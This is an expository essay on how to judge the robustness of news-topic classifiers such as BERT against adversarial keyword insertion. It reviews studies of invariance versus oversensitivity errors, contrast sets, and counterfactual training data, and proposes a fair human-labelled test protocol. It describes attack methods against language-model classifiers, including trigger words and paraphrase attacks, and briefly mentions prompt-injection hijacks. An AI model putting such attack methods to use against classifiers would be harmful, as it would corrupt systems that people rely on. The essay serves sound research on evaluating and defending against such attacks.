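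The reported results are also consistent with BERT having learned a better rule than "ignore the odd word out". Many of the training edits are ungrammatical, so BERT could have learned to discount words that don't fit their sentence grammatically. It would then ignore "football" at the end of headline (a) but still use "Players'" in headline (c).

### What images show about stability

Before anyone built this defence, research on images had drawn attention to the opposite error, ignoring features that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers ignore much of what people use to recognise an object. They built a network that can run backwards from its internal values to an image. They then kept the values that determine the network's answer for one image and replaced all the others with values from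 a second image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it had for the first. They also used a gradient-based search to find similar failures in a standard network.

In a second experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each training picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed which digit it was. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of test pictures without the pixel. When the clue was a background texture instead, and the test pictures had randomly assigned textures, the error rate was 87.8%. The network had learned the clue and largely ignored the digit. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which is low once a few features predict the label, so using the rest does little to lower it further.

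The two errors are closely connected, because a classifier that depends on "online" is too sensitive to that word and not sensitive enough to the rest of the story. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a single misclassified input can count as either error, depending on the starting point. Suppose a classifier assigns headline (b), "Union rejects new online contract offer", to Sci/Tech. This is an oversensitivity error if the original was the union headline without "online". It is an invariance error if the original was a technology headline that someone edited into headline (b), because the prediction should have changed to Business.

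A classifier can also avoid every wrong change of prediction by never changing its prediction, even when the correct label changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* uses the example of a classifier that always gives the same answer. On AG News, a classifier that always answered Business would be right on a quarter of the test items, and no attack could change its predictions. Its low accuracy would reveal the problem, but less extreme cases are harder to spot. The paper also describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. This removes most small disturbances, but it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

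A comparable text classifier might delete the most influential word before choosing a category. Inserting "online" would then not change its prediction, but it could no longer tell headline (c) from the original headline.

### Why one limit cannot fit every change

Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct label:

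$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\}.$$

Suppose a developer trains the classifier to give the same answer after any change up to size $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier has to keep its answer after at least one change that should alter it. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the classifier may still react to larger changes that don't affect the correct label. No value of $\varepsilon$ avoids both problems when some changes that preserve the correct label are larger than some that alter it, which is nearly always the case with simple measures of size.

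For the headlines, the size of a change is the number of inserted words. Headlines (a) and (c) each differ from the original by one inserted word. A classifier that keeps its answer for every one-word insertion handles "football" correctly in (a), but it also labels (c) Business, which is an invariance error if Sports is correct for (c). The topic of a full news item might change only after five or ten words are added, so a limit that suits long items would be too high for headlines.

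Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their program took a picture of a digit, found the most similar training picture of a different digit, and changed the first to look more like the second. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers applied their 70% rule to these labels. When the program could change only a limited number of pixels, typically about 25 of the 784, the human label changed for 55 of 100 pictures. When it could change every pixel, but each by at most 40% of the range from black to white, the human label changed for 37 of 100. One of the researchers also edited 50 pictures by hand within the same limit, and the human label changed for 88% of them.

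On the successful few-pixel edits, an ordinary classifier agreed with people's new labels 80% of the time, while three classifiers designed to resist such changes agreed only 38% to 58% of the time. Another classifier had been mathematically proved to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test pictures under any change within the 40% limit. On the 100 pictures that the program had edited within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another.

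These classifiers can ignore features that matter and still do well on ordinary test pictures. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the dataset contains few pictures halfway between two digits. Features that wouldn't identify a digit in general, such as the number of bright pixels, can therefore predict the labels well. AG News could have the same weakness. If nearly all its stories about unions are in Business, a classifier could ignore whom a union represents and lose almost no test accuracy.

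The argument applies to text too, because it covers any measure of distance that doesn't match people's judgments. The percentages don't carry over, because the image edits were meant to change the label and often did, whereas one new word rarely changes the topic of a forty-word story. SP-Defense also trains on a sample of edits and doesn't force the classifier to keep its answer for all of them. If the edited texts are labeled correctly, the argument doesn't rule out a classifier learning to treat "football" and "Players'" differently.

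### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in text. They tested fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models on two sentence-pair tasks, one of which was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example, both questions were about the difference between analog and digital systems. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in one of them should have made the pair non-duplicates, but BERT still classified them as duplicates, with a probability of 97.6%.

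For their main experiment on natural language inference, they trained the models with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words in the training texts with synonyms. They then attacked the models in two ways, by substituting synonyms, which should not change the answer, and by substituting a single antonym, which usually should. The table gives the attack success rates for BERT.

| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
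|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced training, better version | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much more robust to synonyms but somewhat worse at detecting antonyms. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since A2T reduced synonym errors without clearly increasing antonym errors for either model. Even with ordinary training, BERT missed more than half of the antonym changes.

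Balanced training pulls the vector of a text towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. This reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy on unedited texts, although SAFER still protected better against synonyms.

A developer could apply the same idea to news by pulling "Union rejects new online contract offer" towards the original and pushing "Quarterback rejects new contract offer" away from it. Antonyms would be of little use, because "Union accepts new contract offer" is still a Business story. The developer would need words that change the story's topic, and people to confirm the change. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check each antonym edit, and they chose tasks where an antonym was likely to change the answer.

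### Tests in which the answer should change

A contrast set is a small group of similar texts, usually with different correct labels. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset builders make contrast sets by editing test items just enough to change the correct label. The builders should do this without looking at a model's predictions, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an attack tries to change the model's prediction without changing the correct label.

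A classifier passes a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly, including the original. Its consistency is the share of sets it passes. The table applies this rule to three invented headlines and two imaginary classifiers, one that relies on keywords and one that ignores any one-word change to the original.

| Headline | Correct category | Follows keywords | Ignores one-word changes |
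|---|---|---|---|
| Union rejects new contract offer | Business | Business | Business |
| Union rejects new online contract offer | Business | Sci/Tech | Business |
| Quarterback rejects new contract offer | Sports | Sports | Business |

Both classifiers fail, but an insertion attack with "online" would expose only the first, and the second would look perfectly robust. Headline (c) belongs in such a set only if the category definitions settle whether it is Business or Sports.

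Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about news topics. On film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored about the same on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder to judge. Across the ten datasets, models lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Although a low score reveals a fault, a high one cannot prove that the classifier would be right about similar texts outside the set. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so editing a few hundred news items would be practical.

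Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits for training. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to fit the opposite label, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam.

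An LSTM trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewrites. Trained on the rewrites alone, it scored 89.1% on rewrites and 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. Combining them helps because a word unrelated to the opinion, such as the name of a film genre, usually appears in both versions of a review and so stops predicting the label. The rewrites evidently have patterns of their own, which explains why they were a poor substitute for the originals. BERT did better than the LSTM on the rewritten reviews, but its accuracy on natural language inference fell by more than 30 points when Kaushik and colleagues tested it on pairs with a rewritten first sentence.

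### Rewritten news stories as training data

*Truth or Twist?* (2025) includes a rare test of this approach on news topics. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 500 AG News items, then repeated the training with a rewritten version of each item added. Five models produced the rewrites using the FIZLE method, and seven automatic judges labeled each model's rewrites, giving 35 combinations of writer and judge.

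All 35 raised accuracy on the ordinary test set, from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, but lowered it on the rewritten stories that people had labelled, from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%. Guessing among the four categories would give about 25%. The extra training data made BERT better at sorting ordinary news but didn't help it recognise when a rewrite had changed a story's category.

Wrong labels are probably part of the reason. The fine-tuned BERT judge assigned a new category to far fewer of the rewrites than people did, for example 31% against 80% for one writer. Many rewrites would then have entered training with their old labels, as in the example with headline (c). Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because labels from Phi-4, which detected many more of the changes, didn't help either. The rewrites were also often garbled, like the baseball report with "stock market"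 in it, and people's labels for them were not very consistent. For film reviews, where a few changed words can clearly reverse the opinion, the same method improved accuracy on the rewrites in every combination, from 51.6% to as much as 60.0%.

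## The argument that keyword insertion is a fair test

Papers on attacks seldom set out in full why a successful keyword insertion counts against a classifier. Xu and colleagues, for example, call adversarial vulnerability a severe security issue because recent attacks succeed on more than 80% of texts. That conclusion depends on several steps:

1. A robust classifier gives two texts the same answer whenever they have the same correct category.
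2. Inserting the keyword leaves the correct category unchanged.
3. So a classifier that changes its answer has made an error.
4. The rate at which a search finds such errors measures a kind of robustness that matters in use.
5. So a high attack success rate shows that the classifier is not robust.

Step 3 requires the original answer to have been right, and step 5 requires the tested edits to be a good guide to other edits, but the list states neither condition.

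### Stories near a boundary

Singh and colleagues attacked an AG News item headed "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours", about a Senate vote on rules for commercial human spaceflight. The item could go under World as politics or under Sci/Tech as space news. Suppose a classifier reasonably gives Sci/Tech 52% and World 48%, and someone inserts "Republican" before "Bill". The word is weak evidence of a political story, so it multiplies the odds of World by only 1.2, but that puts World ahead at 53%. The predicted category changes even though the change in probability is reasonable. Any classifier that must choose one category has boundaries where weak evidence can change its prediction, so it is too strict to require that the prediction never change while the correct category stays the same.

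A tester could improve the rule by counting a change only if the classifier was at least 80% confident in both answers. In the space tourism example, the classifier was unsure both before and after the insertion. But when Liang's group added "historic" to the entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange, the network switched from one confident answer to another, and being near a boundary doesn't explain that change. A news site could use a similar threshold and send stories to an editor when the classifier is less confident.

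This works only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that the classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. An attack may also distort the confidence. *JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacks a decision model called Jev, points out that researchers usually test confidence thresholds on harmless inputs. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* tested them under attack, though with planted notes instead of keywords, and found that the scores often distinguished the attacked texts but did not reliably block the attacks.

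### Words that add a subject

The second step fails for headline (c), "Players' union rejects new contract offer", if the category definitions put athletes' pay disputes under Sports. The inserted word adds a subject that the classifier should respond to.

Automatic checks can miss a change of topic. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a language model to write paraphrases that fool sentiment classifiers. They rejected a paraphrase if another model gave at least a 20% probability that it contradicted the original. The check makes sense for sentiment, where a contradiction often reverses the label. But headline (c) implies "Union rejects new contract offer", because a players' union is a union, so there is no contradiction to detect. Most inserted nouns and adjectives make a headline more specific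 in the same way, so they would pass the check whether or not they changed the topic.

Another approach is to assume that some insertions don't change a text's correct label. For *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacks on several language tasks, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) added random web addresses to some texts and phrases such as "and true is true" to others, without having readers check the labels. Skipping that check is reasonable for a meaningless web address, but an attacker chooses a topic keyword because it suggests another category.

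The best defence of the second step is that a tester can choose insertions for which it holds. The union headline is still about a labour dispute after "football" is added to the end, and one extra word usually doesn't change the topic of a full news item. In the survey by Xu's group, readers mostly confirmed the original label.

That survey covered attacks on a fine-tuned BERT, and the share of confirmed labels could be much lower for a better classifier. Suppose 5 of every 100 insertions change the correct category, and the classifier changes its answer on all five. If it also changes its answer on 60% of the other 95, it makes 62 changes, of which 8% are justified. A much better classifier might change its answer on the same five and on 1% of the other 95. It would make about six changes, of which 84% would be justified. The attack success rate therefore becomes a worse measure of error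 as classifiers improve, unless people check the altered texts.

### Doubtful starting labels

If two texts have the same single correct category and the classifier gives them different answers, at least one answer is wrong, though not necessarily the one for the altered text. An attack program counts that answer as the error because it starts from texts where the classifier agrees with the gold label. But the relabelling experiment by Huang's group showed that many gold labels are doubtful.

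Sometimes the predictions before and after an insertion are both acceptable. Another item that Singh and colleagues attacked is about a "new Greece" beaming after the success of the Games, and whether this will raise the country's standing in Europe. World and Sports both fit. If inserting "Olympic" before "Games" changed the prediction from World to Sports, the attack would count as a success, but few readers would call the new prediction a mistake.

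One can reply that the inconsistency is a fault even when neither answer is wrong. Someone who reads only the World feed would see or miss the Greek story depending on a word that added nothing to it. This complaint is fair whatever the gold label is, but a tester should report such changes as inconsistency, not as errors.

### What a search can show

The fourth step connects the search to ordinary use, and the connection is weak if the search is long enough. Suppose it tries $N$ edits to a story, and each has an independent probability $p$ of changing the answer. The search then succeeds with probability

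$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

An average AG News item allows about 1.3 million one-word insertions. If only one insertion in a million changes the classifier's answer, a random stray word will almost never do so, but an exhaustive search will still succeed on 73% of stories. The exact figure would differ because edits to the same story are not really independent, but a high attack success rate is compatible with very rare errors.

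In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend searching for failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A search is a better way to find rare failures, and an attacker will search too.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues suggest comparing every attack with a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets the input wrong. The predictions of the BERT classifier that Xu's group trained differed from the gold label on 6.3% of unedited AG News test items. A publisher with many stories to place could exploit such mistakes without inserting a word. If attackers are likely to do this, ordinary accuracy matters more than the result of a search over a million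 edits.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, takes a different view in it. He argues that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. A word that works on many stories can cause errors with all three properties. The trigger word "abandonware", for instance, nearly halved an LSTM's accuracy on AG News without a new search for each story. Similarly, Roth and colleagues found that their paraphrasing model could soften a text's sentiment, whatever its true label, by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end. They banned this to get more interesting attacks, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid it.

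People can also find edits with very few attempts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 43 crowd workers replaced words in film reviews to mislead a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. The successful edits that kept the sentiment took 10.9 queries on average, compared with about 290 to 141,000 for four attack programs. However, the workers' screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and the count excludes the queries needed for that. Only 58% of the workers' successful edits kept the review's sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

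The fourth step is therefore plausible when one word works on many stories, or when the search takes only a few attempts. It is much weaker when a program needs thousands of queries to find a different word for each story.

### From a success rate to a verdict

The final step is that a classifier is not robust if keyword insertion often succeeds against it. This is sound if readers have confirmed the errors and "robust" means robust to that kind of insertion. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack within the stated limits works, so one working attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

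Inferring from a low rate that a classifier is robust is much riskier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a score against one fixed attack is informative only if that attack would probably find the errors that exist. A classifier can also resist one kind of edit and fail on another. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attacks limited to small pixel changes. An attack that could change the background by any amount, but nothing else, fooled it every time. Drawing random lines across the picture fooled it after a median of six attempts. Likewise, a news classifier that ignores an inserted "online" might still change its answer if someone rewrote the whole headline.

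### Three uses of the test

The purpose of a robustness test should determine its method, as Carlini and colleagues argue. Keyword insertion has at least three uses. It can help a developer check whether a classifier relies too much on certain words, a news site estimate how well its classifier would withstand a particular attacker, and researchers rank classifiers. The table shows which steps of the argument each use depends on.

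| Step | Diagnosing keyword reliance | Estimating security | Ranking classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, same answer | Needed, except near a boundary | Not needed | Needed |
| Insertion leaves the category unchanged | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A changed answer is an error | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| The search rate matters in use | Not needed | Needed for the stated attacker | Needed if the ranking is to guide use |
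| What a high rate shows | These words count for too much | This attacker will often succeed | Little without a fair comparison |

The most modest argument for keyword insertion is that it helps developers diagnose a classifier's faults. The test can reveal a fault even if nobody would attack the classifier and the predicted topic stays the same. If inserting "online" into a story about a strike lowers the probability of Business from 95% to 60%, the classifier gives the word too much weight.

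Observing which texts contain a keyword is a poor substitute for inserting it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared a list of political keywords with the labels that GPT-4.1-mini gave to people's conversations with AI. The list matched 6.9% of the conversations, and the model labelled only 26.6% of those as political, so a keyword evidently wasn't always enough to produce that label. But the comparison can't show how much a keyword influenced the model, because conversations with and without the keywords also differ in other ways.

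For security, a mistake matters even if the story was near a boundary, because it still appears in the wrong feed. If the inserted word really changed the category, the new feed is right and the site has lost nothing. The site also has to consider how often attacks happen. If attackers write a share $q$ of the stories, the classifier's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,A_{\text{attacked}}.$$

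In experiments by Xu and colleagues, BERT with ordinary training classified 93.7% of stories correctly. SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of those, which reduced accuracy to about 16%. BERT trained with random replacements had an accuracy of 92.0% on ordinary stories and about 31% under attack. By the formula, the more resistant classifier is the better choice only if attackers write more than about 10% of the stories. The 10% is only an illustration, because the experiments tested word replacement rather than insertion and counted some justified changes of label as errors.

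Ranking classifiers demands the most of the test, because the test must also treat every classifier alike. Two measures from Xu and colleagues rank BERT and DistilBERT in opposite orders. On AG News test items, the share of text-word pairs in which the word could not change the text's classification was 90.1% for BERT and 91.6% for DistilBERT, so DistilBERT looks slightly more robust. But SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of stories against BERT and 89.9% against DistilBERT, which suggests that BERT is more robust. On film reviews, the first measure favored BERT and the second favored DistilBERT.

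The conflict arises because an attack success rate counts an attack on a story as successful if a single edit works, however many others fail. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that this favours defences that protect some inputs completely over those that partly protect all of them. A persistent attacker needs only one working edit, but the share of edits that succeed is more relevant to the effect of a random stray word.

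A test set can also be unfair to the model that helped to create it. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to remove easy questions from four datasets, none of them about news. The ranking of the models depended on which one did the filtering, and models did especially badly on sets filtered with the same pre-trained model. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which annotators disagreed. Altered headlines chosen because they fool BERT could have the same faults, so they would be a poor basis for ranking BERT against other classifiers.

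### A fair protocol

In a fair test, the tester writes category definitions before seeing any predictions. These definitions settle foreseeable overlaps, such as whether an athletes' pay dispute is Business or Sports. The tester also chooses the keywords and a rule for placing them in advance, so that each headline has one altered version, whether or not that version fools the classifier.

Readers then label the original and altered headlines without knowing which are which, and nobody sees both versions of a headline. Wang and colleagues' procedure for *Adversarial GLUE* is a useful example. Their crowd workers practised on 20 examples with feedback and had to get 85% right to qualify. Five workers then labelled each altered text, and at least four had to agree. For news, the answers to the practice examples should follow the new definitions, not the gold labels.

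The report should list unsettled cases separately instead of dropping them or counting them as successes. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 reviews whose average rating was exactly midway between negative and positive, although these are the texts whose label an edit can most easily change. In *Adversarial GLUE*, the average success rate on film reviews fell from 63.5% to 6.5% after all the checks. Readers' judgments caused only part of that fall, and the corrected rate alone does not show how much came from each check. Across the benchmark, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, mostly because they did not fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because readers disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

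The tester also needs a control with neutral words, such as "Tuesday", in the same places. Xu and colleagues found that an average vocabulary word could flip the classification of 9.1% of AG News texts if it replaced the right word. An insertion test may have a similar background rate, and only the excess over it is due to the keywords. If the program tries "online" in 44 positions, it should try "Tuesday" in the same 44. Some language models give different answers to the same text, so the tester should also run the unedited headlines twice. *JevAdvBench* uses a similar correction, called a "noise floor".

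The test should also include matched edits that change the correct category, as contrast sets do. In their work on balanced training, Chen and colleagues call a model's failure to respond to such edits "obstinacy" and note that researchers have studied it less than the opposite error.

To estimate security, the tester also has to state a threat model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets leak. For a news site, the tester could assume that the attacker has a leaked list of the words that most affect the classifier, but only a few attempts.

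### One hundred invented headlines

Suppose a tester applies this protocol to 100 business headlines for which the classifier's answer matches the gold label, inserting one keyword into each. The table groups the headlines by the readers' verdicts, and all the numbers are invented.

| Readers' verdict | Headlines | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original not clearly Business | 12 | 8 |
| Business before and after | 66 | 20 |
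| Business before, another category after | 10 | 7 |
| Business before, unsettled after | 12 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** |

The usual attack success rate is 40%, but only 20 of the 40 changes are clear oversensitivity errors. Seven are correct if the classifier chose the same new category as the readers. The other 13 belong on a separate line of the report. Of the 66 headlines that readers kept in Business, the classifier got 20 wrong, an error rate of 30% with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

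The tester then inserts "Tuesday" in the same positions in those 66 headlines, and the prediction changes on five. The keywords therefore changed about 15 more predictions than a neutral word would have, or 23% of the 66. This is the most useful figure for a developer who wants to know how much the classifier relies on keywords.

The classifier also kept its answer on three of the ten headlines that had moved to another category. Ten is too few for a reliable rate, so the tester writes 40 more one-word edits that change the category, and readers confirm the new categories. The classifier keeps its old answer on nine of these, so its invariance error rate is 12 in 50, or 24%.

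In the security estimate, the attacker is a press officer who has a leaked word list and can try five versions of each headline. Of the 88 headlines that were clearly Business at the start, the press officer moves 44 (50%) into another feed with a version that readers still call Business. This rate is higher than the original 40% because the attacker gets five attempts per headline, while the main test uses a single insertion.

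Suppose researchers compare two other classifiers, A and B, on the 76 headlines with a clear category before and after the insertion. Of these headlines, 66 stayed in Business and ten moved to another category. Classifier A changes its answer on 10 of the 66 and correctly changes it on all ten that moved. Classifier B changes its answer on 14 of the 66 and correctly changes it on only two of the ten. Every changed answer counts as a success for the attack, so it succeeds 20 times against A and 16 against B. B therefore appears more robust, although it makes 22 errors on the altered headlines and A makes 10.
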